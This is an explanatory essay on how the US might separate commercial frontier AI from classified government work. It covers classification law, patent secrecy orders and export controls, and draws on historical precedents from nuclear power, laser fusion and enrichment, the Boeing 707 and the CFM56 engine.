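# Dividing Commercial AI Development from Classified Government Work

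## What it means to divide commercial AI from classified work

Dividing commercial AI from classified work would mean that a government classifies some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), or some facts about them. Companies would keep selling other models, or weaker versions of the same ones, to everybody else. A government restricts classified information, by law or order, to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Governments have often kept a technology secret for military or intelligence use while companies sold something related to the public.

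In the United States, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the frontier models. The government is a customer, and it has recently begun to influence when new models are released to the public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this company-led development with that of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, in which states played a much larger role.

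Commercial AI is hard to divide from classified work because the same model can write software, speed up research and break into networks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, can detect very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which cuts the time a hacker needs to mount an attack. A list of the flaws in a bank's software is useful both to the bank's security staff and to a criminal.

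President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs US officials to set a classified threshold of hacking ability, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Officials therefore already face a tradeoff, because restricting such a model would deny community banks a good way to find their own security flaws, but selling it freely would also make it available to criminals who target banks.

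Aircraft makers never had quite this problem, because an airliner can share a bomber's wings and engines without having a bomb bay. It is still unclear whether developers can remove the ability to break into computer systems from a model that reads code well while leaving its other abilities intact.

### Three arrangements

People often mean different things by separating civilian from secret work. In a downstream arrangement, classified work comes first, and companies later build commercial products from what the government releases. Nuclear power stations followed the wartime bomb project in this way. In a parallel arrangement, classified and commercial work go on at the same time under different rules. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, designs secret ciphers while universities and companies publish theirs.

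AI in 2026 follows a commercial-first arrangement, in which companies develop the technology and the government adapts it for secret use. Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A presidential memo soon called for deeper partnerships with AI companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, and directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

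The sequence matters because it determines who holds the knowledge when the argument about secrecy begins. A government that built a technology itself can release it piece by piece, but one that arrives second has to ask, pay or compel a company to stop talking about something the company already has and perhaps sells. Arrangements also change. A commercial-first field becomes parallel once agencies develop secret models of their own, and a government that took over the leading companies would be trying to make the field downstream.

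### What a government could keep secret

The phrase "secret AI" is too vague to be very useful, because a government or company could keep at least six things secret: a model's weights, its training methods, the sites where it runs, its test results, the discoveries it makes, and its existence. Keeping one of these secret does not make the others secret.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Many companies keep their weights secret but still sell access, since customers send questions to the company's computers and get back only answers. The public therefore loses fairly little when weights are kept secret. However, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing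 weights.

Training methods spread differently from model weights. Researchers carry methods from job to job, and a rival who learns a better one can train a comparable model without access to the original's weights. A thief who copies the weights gets that model, but not necessarily the method for training the next one. US law may also treat the two differently. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the constitutional protection of speech probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not weights.

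A data centre for frontier models is too large to hide, but the work inside it is easier to conceal, so an agency can classify that work without keeping the building secret. Guards and fences protect the weights stored there, but not methods that researchers have already published.

The government's test results for a commercial model can be secret. The benchmark for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a customer might buy a model without learning how the government scored it. Customers can still run their own tests and publish the results.

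In December 2026, a model's discoveries became a secret separate from the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist but withheld their methods and the exact timing. The secret is mathematical, so it would stay dangerous even if both companies deleted the models. It could also come out without a leak, because two companies found such weaknesses independently and a third laboratory may do so too. Keeping a discovery secret therefore also depends on controlling models, and Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that these do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

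The most extreme option is to hide a model's existence. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the basic US rules on classification, allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is classified. The cryptography case did not go that far, because the public knows that the two companies have unreleased models, even though it cannot use them.

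### The legal tools

A US official who wants secrecy can choose among several legal tools, and they bind different people.

Ordinary classification follows the 2009 order. An authorised official may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it belongs to a listed category, such as weapons systems, cryptology, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The level depends on the expected damage, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must also set a date for declassification. If the official cannot determine an earlier date, the term is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. These limits have exceptions, such as for the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials may not classify information to restrain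 competition, or classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security.

For AI, another condition in the Obama administration's order matters more than any of these. The information must be owned by the US government, produced by or for it, or under its control. A model that a company trains with its own money and staff does not obviously meet this condition, but a version it builds for an agency under contract can.

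Nuclear weapons information follows a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, even if a private person with no government ties produced it. Because the rule reaches private work, Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, though Congress has created no such category for AI.

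An agency grants a security clearance to an individual. It investigates the person's background and determines that they are eligible. The person must then sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. A clearance binds the person who accepts it, and someone who leaves an agency may not take classified information with them. At a company that does both commercial and classified work, a researcher who learns a useful technique on a classified project therefore cannot simply use it on a commercial one.

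If the head of an interested agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order. The US patent office (USPTO) notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of order. One aims to prevent unlawful export while allowing the widest possible use of the technical data, another requires the applicant to handle the data like other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An order lasts a year, and agencies can renew it repeatedly. Applicants may petition to change or lift an order, though the USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to lift one.

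That number is small compared with the 6,471 orders that the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists as in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. Most secrecy orders cover work that the government sponsored, but the Federation of American Scientists counted 49 orders in fiscal year 2016 on private inventors who had no government support. Secrecy orders can therefore silence a private party, but the process starts with a patent application, which a company never files if it keeps its weights and training recipes as trade secrets.

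Export controls restrict sending a technology abroad or giving it to foreign nationals, and they bind private people and companies whether or not the government funded the technology. The President can place an item on the United States Munitions List, after which exporting it requires a licence. Mark and Scher recount how the list once covered encryption software, and how Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, argued in court that he was therefore not free to teach it, present it at conferences or publish it. Domestic sales can remain legal, so export controls suit a government that wants domestic customers to have a product and foreign rivals to go without it. They work poorly for anything that spreads by publication.

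None of these tools clearly lets an official classify a frontier model because it is dangerous. Mark and Scher allow that emergency powers might cover one in a true emergency, but they think Congress would have to pass a new law to create a standing system of approvals. President Trump specified in Executive Order 14409 that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Much of the secrecy around AI in 2026 therefore depends on companies' own choices. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, but they do not mention an order to keep quiet.

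### The historical claim

People who hope that secrecy and commerce can coexist rely heavily on history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential version of this view in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He expects the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, but he says this would not reserve civilian uses for the government.

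His first example is nuclear power. The government harnessed the chain reaction and kept the weapons for itself, and private civilian nuclear energy then flourished in the 1960s and 1970s. His second is Boeing, which developed the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707, the airliner that opened the jet age. He also briefly mentions radar, satellites, rockets, gene technology and wartime factories. Superintelligence would follow the same pattern, with the government keeping military uses and companies pursuing civilian applications "once the initial peril has passed".

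The passage treats two different arrangements as one. With the power station and the 707, military work came first and a civilian product followed. Boeing today does both kinds of work in parallel, and Aschenbrenner notes that it can sell stealth fighters only to the government but can sell airliners privately. AI today fits neither arrangement, because the civilian product is already on sale. Aschenbrenner also doesn't say who would decide that the peril has passed, or how a company could sell a model for civilian uses when the same weights also have military uses.

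*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the need for a government takeover. If advanced AI is like a single oracle and army that can carry out any command, governments will fight to keep everyone else from having it. If it is closer to "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and knowledge, a government can protect its military applications without controlling the whole industry that supplies it. Most of what people now buy AI for fits the second description. Claude Mythos Preview fits it less well, because the general-purpose model is itself very close to a weapon.

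Asking the same four questions about each historical case can test Aschenbrenner's claim. The first is who paid for the work, because a government that financed a technology generally had a contract or an owner's rights to enforce, which it lacks over a privately financed model. The second is whether Congress, an agency, a court, or the company itself drew the line between secret and open. The third is how long the restriction lasted, since ten years may be tolerable for a reactor design but is a very long time for an AI model. The fourth is whether the restriction ended because of a judgement that the danger had passed or because a foreign supplier was already selling the same thing.

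## Nuclear power: a civilian industry after a government monopoly

Nuclear power, Aschenbrenner's first example, is also the clearest case of a downstream arrangement. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, as part of the secret wartime bomb project. American companies could not own reactors until 1954. December 1963 was the first time a utility ordered one because it expected the electricity to be cheaper than coal power.

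### From monopoly to licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the wartime nuclear programme from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The government owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that made it, so companies could work in the field only as its contractors. The Act's category of secret information, Restricted Data, covered atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate power, so an engineer's drawing of a nuclear power station was secret from the moment it was made.

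Congress had considered a narrower rule. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, recounts that Senator Brien McMahon's first draft left basic science open and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it difficult to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for secrecy. Congress ended up restricting the whole field and leaving the commission to release information bit by bit. The Senate committee's report predicted that other nations would eventually discover the secrets.

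By 1953 companies were pressing for access to reactor technology. The commission's director of classification told Congress that the agency had to release at least as much reactor data as other countries had published, because withholding the same facts at home was pointless. Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, wanted to go further and reverse the rule, so that atomic information would be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or the commission found a positive reason to restrict it.

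The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the born-secret rule but let companies own reactors under licence. It also made declassification easier. Quist explains that the Atomic Energy Commission could previously release information only if publication would not adversely affect national security. After 1954 it asked whether publication posed an "undue risk", which let officials weigh the danger against the benefit.

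Congress opened the field while the danger was still growing, rather than after Aschenbrenner's "initial peril" had passed. The United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953. President Eisenhower argued for the change on the grounds that the American monopoly of 1946 no longer existed and that the old restrictions, including secrecy about reactors, were holding back useful work at home and with allies.

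| Event | Date | Time since the first reactor |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor, Chicago | December 1942 | – |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | August 1946 | 3 years 8 months |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | August 1954 | 11 years 8 months |
| First access permits | April 1955 | 12 years 4 months |
| Shippingport reactor starts | December 1957 | 15 years |
| Oyster Creek order | December 1963 | 21 years |

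Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, is usually considered the first reactor ordered on commercial terms. Private companies had already paid for a large plant at Dresden, near Chicago, which opened in 1960, but they built it partly to gain experience. Even the Oyster Creek terms were generous, because General Electric sold its early plants at fixed prices and lost money on them. The order came more than nine years after Congress allowed private reactors, so the industry clearly needed more than legal permission.

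### How companies got access to secrets

A company with a reactor licence still needed to know how to build a reactor, and much of that knowledge was Restricted Data. From 1951 the commission let a few companies study it in organised groups, and Quist counts 18 of these by December 1954. In April 1955 the commission replaced this arrangement with the much broader access permit, which allowed a company to use secret nuclear information in its own business.

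A company applied for a permit by describing its business and what it would do with the information. The commission could then grant access to Confidential data and, in particular categories, to Secret data as well. Even with a permit, the company had to get security clearances for the staff concerned, arrange secure storage, and train people in handling secrets before any employee could read the data. After that, its staff could buy classified reports from a sales office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, attend closed seminars, and discuss classified subjects with other cleared people.

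The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) reported that it had received 686 applications and issued 602 permits by the end of 1955. Of these permits, 430 covered only Confidential data. Utilities and their associated companies held 132 permits and makers of metal products held 107, but the list also includes 17 banks and investment companies and 25 insurance organisations, which could hardly price the risk of a reactor without knowing how it worked.

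The permit system still exists. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), an applicant for most Confidential data needs only a potential use for it, while an applicant for Secret data must show a need. Permits do not give access to weapons designs, and corporations organised under foreign law cannot apply. A permit holder pays for its employees' clearances and gives up any claim for damages if the government puts a secrecy order on an invention that results from the access.

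The terms are much stricter for uranium enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A company must show that it has the money and skill for the business. It must report to the Department of Energy every quarter and license its enrichment inventions to the government at reasonable royalties, and to other companies if the department asks. These terms apply even if the company doesn't want the government's data.

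Access permits suited nuclear power because the government knew much more about it than the companies did. This is mostly not true of AI, where the companies already know how to build the models. A similar permit could still be useful for sharing what only the government knows, such as the classified results of its tests.

The commission also released information to the public. It kept a guide to the topics its reviewers could declassify, and it agreed on the rules with Britain and Canada so that one country would not publish what another was protecting. New rules for reactors took effect in April 1955. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* explains that declassifying a single concept can make many documents eligible for release.

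Reviewers still had to read the documents, since a report on reactors might also contain facts about weapons production. A survey found more than 20,000 reports of possible civilian value. The commission gathered about 35 technical staff at Oak Ridge, who reviewed more than 2,000 a week. Of the first 6,000, they declassified about a third, lowered another third from Secret to Confidential, and left the rest unchanged. The review was fairly quick for a backlog of this size, but it began more than twelve years after the first reactor.

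Some outsiders thought the system still did a lot of damage. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that only the declassification officials really knew what was open, so people outside government did not dare to publish an original thought. An early version of the 1954 bill would have ended the secrecy of each piece of Restricted Data after three years unless officials found a specific reason to extend it, but Congress left this out.

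### What the government supplied besides information

The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was partly a naval project. Admiral Hyman Rickover's team had been designing a reactor for an aircraft carrier when the Eisenhower administration cancelled that work in 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission then had the team adapt the design for a power station. Westinghouse developed and built the nuclear part, and the utility Duquesne Light built the conventional part and ran the plant. The government owned the reactor and sold its steam to Duquesne, which had contributed $5 million towards the reactor's cost. Describing this as a private company commercialising declassified research would be misleading.

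The government also supplied the fuel. Most American power reactors need enriched uranium, and at first only the commission could provide it. The government leased the material to users and remained its owner until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. No utility would have built an enrichment plant to supply one experimental power station, but by the end of 1955 the government had invested about $6.64 billion in nuclear facilities, mainly to make material for weapons.

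To get more companies to build reactors, the commission started a demonstration programme in January 1955. It offered to do some of the research free in its own laboratories, to pay companies for technical results, and to waive its charges for using fuel for up to seven years. In a second round that September, it invited proposals for smaller reactors, of 5,000 to 40,000 kilowatts.

Utilities and manufacturers also said they would not go ahead with nuclear power without some protection from liability for accidents. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could cause $7 billion in property damage, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of that year added up to $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, less than a tenth of the estimated damage.

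Private nuclear power flourished, as Aschenbrenner says, but the government paid for much of what the industry used. AI companies in 2026 don't need this kind of help to find a market, but they could need some if officials asked them to build a separate classified system with only one customer.

### When private research became secret

The born-secret rule caused little trouble as long as everyone in the field worked for the government or got secrets from it under contract. It was never quite clear whether the rule also covered people who worked independently of the government. The Attorney General thought in 1947 that it did, but suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by amending the law, which Congress never did.

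The question became practical in 1960, when several companies began to consider private research on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Officials feared that centrifuges could enrich uranium cheaply in small plants that would be easy to hide. In 1961, the commission extended its permit rules to companies that did not want its information. Later in the decade, Quist writes, it asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and they all complied. The commission also spent about five years trying to write a broader regulation for private nuclear research. It gave up in 1969 after repeated objections that it lacked the legal authority and that the rule would violate freedom of speech.

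That same year the commission had to deal with KMS Industries, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Calculations by Keith Brueckner, a physicist consulting for the company, suggested that lasers could compress a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fused and released energy. If this worked, KMS hoped to build small fusion reactors. But compressing fuel this way is similar to how a hydrogen bomb works.

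In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner recalled that security officials visited him in 1969, told him that his work was classified, and ordered him to stop. He and Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS, appealed to the commissioners, who eventually let the company continue. Brueckner thought that they had been strict but fair and had delayed the work by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression.

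It is debatable how private this research was. Brueckner had consulted for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. He had also done early laser fusion work with a grant from the commission. He said he had not set out to apply the bomb design but accepted that knowing it might have influenced him. An official could reasonably worry that a cleared scientist would take ideas from secret work into a company, and it would be very hard to prove whether he had.

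Because its legal position was weak, the commission signed contracts with companies under which it paid them nothing but could control their information. KMS was then able to raise private money, hire about 40 scientists, build a laser, apply for patents, and announce results. Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) describes a press release that May in which the company reported signs of fusion, although Brueckner told Wellerstein that the details of the method were still classified.

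KMS could not decide for itself what to publish, which put it at a disadvantage against the government's own laboratories. In 1972, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a paper on laser compression in the journal *Nature*. Brueckner remembered being upset because the paper contained material that classification had kept out of his own papers. He also waited more than eleven years for a patent on fuel pellets, which he applied for in July 1970 and the patent office granted in October 1981.

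Even people within the programme disagreed about whether this secrecy was worthwhile. A letter in the papers of a classification panel, collected by the Atomic Energy Commission (1971), argued that declassification would probably stimulate at least as much work in the United States as abroad. The government nevertheless kept parts of Livermore's research secret until a decision in December 1993, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

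KMS never sold a fusion reactor. Staats (1978), in *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser Fusion Program*, found that private investors paid for all its fusion work until 1974, after which it received about $22 million in federal funding. By then its main role was to support the national laboratories, for example by making fuel targets. Brueckner said his team had underestimated the laser energy it needed by a factor of about a thousand. Changing the classification rules would not have fixed that, so secrecy is probably not the main reason KMS never sold a reactor.

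The second important case began in Australia, where the company Silex Systems had been developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers since 1992. The American enrichment company USEC bought rights to the process in 1996. In June 2001 the US Secretary of Energy classified parts of it. The notice in the Federal Register (2001) describes those parts as "privately generated Restricted Data", so the government was not claiming to have produced or paid for them.

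*DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (Secrecy News, 2001) called this the first such use of the Atomic Energy Act in over twenty years, but Secrecy News later issued a correction, reporting that Energy Department officials remembered classifying another private laser enrichment method and some of KMS's technology. As early as 1972, the commission had told people to notify it if they demonstrated a new way to separate isotopes, so that it could advise them on classification.

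Silex did better commercially than KMS, at least on paper. It could not freely publish or sell the classified parts of its process, but it could license the process to approved partners. Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* reports that General Electric agreed to pay Silex royalties of up to 12%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a North Carolina plant to use the process in 2012, despite objections that the technology would help nuclear weapons spread. General Electric and its partner Hitachi never built the plant.

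Silex could earn money from a secret process because customers wanted only the enriched uranium. An AI company is in a similar position when it keeps a model's weights on its own computers and sells the answers. But customers cannot work out how a laser enrichment plant operates from the uranium they buy, while a rival can train its own model on an AI model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

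### The Progressive case

KMS negotiated with the government, and Silex later licensed its process under the government's rules. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, refused to cooperate with the government. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and relied on published material and interviews. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data.

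The department offered to approve a version without those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the injunction seriously restricted the press, but thought that most judges who had to choose would put the right to go on living above press freedom.

While the magazine appealed, a computer programmer named Charles Hansen sent a letter containing much the same information to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in California that planned to print it. The next day, 16 September, *The Madison Press Connection* published the letter. The government dropped both cases on 17 September, just over six months after it had first stopped the article.

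The appeals court therefore never ruled. Nobody knows whether the born-secret rule can lawfully cover something a private person works out from open sources, or whether the injunction was constitutional. Quist says this case is the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply. Mark and Scher think a court would let officials block publication of AI research only if it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Judge Warren believed an article on the hydrogen bomb was dangerous enough, but another judge might well decide otherwise, especially about a paper on training methods.

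In practice, the injunction bound the magazine but could not stop others from reaching the same conclusions. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland had got something important right.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hydrogen bombs did not become common after newspapers printed how they work, largely because the materials were hard to produce. A country needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb, and for decades producing either took enormous plants. The fuel in most power reactors contains about 3% to 5% uranium-235, whereas the uranium in a typical weapon contains around 90%. Reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb, and an inspector can measure the enrichment level. The US government could therefore release much of its reactor information and still control weapons by controlling the material. Centrifuges and laser enrichment worried officials because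 they could make enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide.

Mark and Scher suggest that chips are to AI what fissile material is to nuclear weapons, and that algorithms correspond to nuclear science. The comparison works fairly well for training. Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A government could license those sites, inspect them, or restrict who may buy the chips. Better algorithms would weaken such controls, much as centrifuges weakened nuclear controls, by letting people get the same result with less equipment.

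The comparison is weaker once a model exists. Stealing uranium leaves the owner with less of it, but a model's weights can be copied without removing the original, and running the copy takes far less computing power than training the model did. The government also owned the uranium and leased it out, whereas private companies own most AI chips and use them for many ordinary purposes. Inspectors have no agreed measurement, like the percentage of uranium-235, for determining whether a model is suitable only for civilian use.

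AI also differs from nuclear power in who has the knowledge. In 1946 nearly everyone in the United States who knew how to build a reactor had worked for the government, under secrecy rules they had accepted. Officials today could classify new methods for training frontier models, but they would have trouble making secret the ones that have already spread.

Finally, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 closed no nuclear power stations, because none existed. When Congress relaxed the rules in 1954, it gave companies a new business. Classifying a frontier model that is already on sale would take a product away from its owner and customers, and the owner would probably sue. KMS is a closer precedent for the AI companies of 2026 than Shippingport is, because it was a private company whose own research led it into a secret field. But KMS had no product on the market when it was ordered to stop, so a few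 months' delay did not harm any customers.

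## Jet aircraft and engines, and the measured effects of military research

Aschenbrenner's second example is the Boeing 707, which he describes as an airliner built on bomber technology. He is roughly right about the engineering, but he leaves out who paid for the aircraft, and its history has little to do with releasing secrets. The CFM56, an airliner engine that shares its core with a bomber's engine, is a better test. Officials first refused to let the technology leave the country, then allowed it.

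### The Boeing 707

By the early 1950s Boeing knew more about large jets than any other company, because it had developed the B-47 and B-52 bombers for the Air Force. It used this experience to build a prototype jet transport, the Model 367-80, or "Dash 80". Smithsonian Magazine's *Dash 80* describes the prototype as a logical descendant of the two bombers and not a great engineering gamble.

Boeing took a large financial risk, though. It spent $16 million of its own money on the Dash 80 and had no orders when the aircraft first flew in 1954. Boeing's *Dash 80 on Renton Tarmac* equates that spending to two-thirds of the company's net profits from the post-war years.

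Boeing hoped to sell the design to the military first, so the prototype had few windows, no seats and two large cargo doors. The Air Force needed a jet tanker that could keep pace with the B-52, according to Boeing's *KC-135 marks 70 years in flight* (2026), and became the first customer. Accounts differ on the timing and size of the first order. Boeing says the Air Force ordered 29 tankers a week after the first flight, while This Day in Aviation gives a first order of 24, soon raised to 250. Boeing eventually built 732 of the original version, the KC-135A. Airlines began flying the 707 in 1958.

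Fortune's *The Selling of the 707* (1957) reported that Boeing owned only 30% of its floor space and leased a large part of its facilities from the government. Its military backlog was $2.3 billion, almost all for bombers and tankers. Boeing would presumably have needed the government's permission to build airliners in the leased facilities, and the Air Force had good reason to object if building them delayed its tankers.

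The 707 therefore fits two of the three arrangements, because its design was downstream of the bombers and Boeing produced the airliner and the tanker in parallel from the same prototype. The two look very similar but differ structurally, so Boeing could sell airlines the 707 without selling them the tanker.

According to Boeing's account, the company itself chose to develop the Dash 80 in secret, and it picked a model number that would make the plane look like an improved version of an older propeller transport. The 707 is good evidence that military contracts can give a company skills, factories and a first customer, but much weaker evidence about how a government can release classified technology.

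### An airliner engine with a bomber's core

In November 1971 General Electric (GE) and SNECMA, the French national engine maker, agreed to develop an engine for single-aisle airliners. GE planned to use the core of the F101, an engine it was developing for the B-1 bomber. An engine's core consists of the compressor, the combustion chamber and the turbine that drives the compressor. It withstands the highest temperatures and pressures in the engine, so it is usually the hardest part to make. Under the original plan, GE would ship the core to France in 1973, and SNECMA would add French components to complete the engine.

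The Nixon administration refused GE an export licence in 1972. According to GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected that the licence would give a foreign government critical US-funded technology years before the F101 could enter service on the bomber. FlightGlobal reports that the Defense Department also feared the technology would reach the Soviet Union.

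GE returned in early 1973 with a compromise. Nixon's adviser Peter Flanigan, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for International Economic Affairs*, described its terms:

- GE would not export the core until late 1974.
- GE, rather than SNECMA, would take charge of integrating the engine.
- The most sensitive testing would take place in the United States.

The Defense Department still thought the physical safeguards were inadequate and preferred an all-American engine. But developing the new engine would cost about $350 million, and neither GE nor its main American competitor, Pratt & Whitney, seemed willing to pay that alone. Congress did not seem willing to fund an American alternative either. Flanigan also argued that working with the French would make an all-European engine consortium less likely.

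Officials then disagreed about the price. The government had spent about $100 million on the parts of the B-1 core that the new engine would use. Its contract with GE entitled it to recover some of this from foreign commercial sales, and officials expected to recover $45–50 million. GE offered a royalty of $20,000 per engine, or about $80 million in total, which implies a forecast of 4,000 engines. The Defense Department wanted about $100 million, half of it before any sales, partly because the government would be releasing the core three years earlier than its usual practice allowed. But the law did not let officials give a low payment as the explicit reason for refusing a licence, and they could not force GE to pay more than its existing contract required.

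Nixon and the French president, Georges Pompidou, cleared the way for the project at a meeting in Reykjavik in May 1973. Nixon's formal decision on 4 June made the licence conditional on an agreement with France to protect the technology and on an understanding that France would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft.

The refusal lasted about a year. The administration reversed it because of trade, development costs and relations with France, although the Defense Department still believed the technology needed protection. A 1976 White House paper in the Ford Library describes the GE deal as a precursor to a joint venture that Pratt & Whitney then wanted with European companies.

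The engine was far more successful than forecast. GE and SNECMA's joint company, CFM International, has delivered 42,500 engines of all types to more than 650 operators, according to Aviation Week's *Check 6 Revisits*. The government's royalty covered only the CFM56, and only for several years.

### Selling a product without its secrets

GE could work with SNECMA without sharing everything it knew because the two companies could divide the engine into parts. SNECMA had to know the core's dimensions, how much air passed through it, and the loads and temperatures where its own parts joined GE's, but not how GE made the turbine blades. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, an engineering paper on the programme, discusses how the companies divided responsibilities, controlled these interfaces and handled security. The first complete engine ran in Evendale, Ohio, in June 1974, according to CFM International,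 so the partners could test the whole design before the core was due to go to France.

An AI company does something similar when it sells access to a model and keeps the weights. In one respect it is better protected than GE, which shipped the core inside every finished engine, where an airline could take it apart. But a thief can use stolen weights immediately, while someone who has a turbine blade still has to work out how to cast one.

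The bigger difference is that officials had no reason to fear an airliner that used the F101's core. They only wanted to stop others from learning to build the core. Officials also worry about what customers will do with a model that finds software flaws, and keeping the weights secret does not help with that. A company would have to control what the model does for each customer, which GE never had to do for an airline.

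Even finished engines remained subject to export controls. Almost 50 years after the CFM56 dispute, GE still needed the US government's permission to export the LEAP-1C, a later CFM engine that contained GE technology, for a Chinese airliner. Press reports in early 2020 said the Trump administration was considering a refusal. Forecast International's *US Gives Green Light for LEAP Engine Export to China* (2020) reports that the government granted the license that April.

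### Does military research help private research?

Individual cases cannot show whether companies would have done as well without military money. Economists have tried to measure its effect, mainly by comparing industries or places that received different amounts.

Government research may crowd out private research, for example by hiring scientists whom companies would otherwise employ. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) studied this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, using data on industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, and on individual French companies. Governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore used predicted changes in defence research to isolate funding changes that were less likely to depend on an industry's own prospects.

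Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research crowded in private research, meaning that companies spent more on their own research as a result. On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or company by 5% to 6%. The extra private research raised productivity. Government funding in one country also increased private research in the same industry abroad, which is good for the world economy but less welcome to officials who want to keep a national lead.

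These percentages are hard to apply to frontier AI, where companies already pay for most of the research. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on a field in which companies spend $100 billion. If the average held, another $100 million of public money would bring in at least $5 billion of private money, which is not believable. The study also does not show what happens when a government classifies research that companies have paid for, because it measures the effect of funding.

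Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied a much larger change. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars on research by universities and companies. Before the war, the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture. Gross and Sampat collected records of all 2,254 contracts and linked the resulting inventions to patents from 1930 to 1970. They then compared clusters, each one field of technology in one county, by the share of their 1941–48 patents that the office had funded.

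Before 1940, patenting followed similar trends in clusters that later received more of this funding and those that received less, but the trends then diverged. Doubling the wartime-funded share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the office set up its main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell, and by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war level.

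Gross and Sampat think the contracts led to this growth by starting local concentrations of researchers and companies, which then attracted others. Wartime contractors and patents citing the wartime inventions did not account for most of the growth, and continued government funding did not explain it. The effect came entirely from counties that were already among the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s. Some of the gap may reflect research moving between places, although American patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50% more than patenting in Britain and France.

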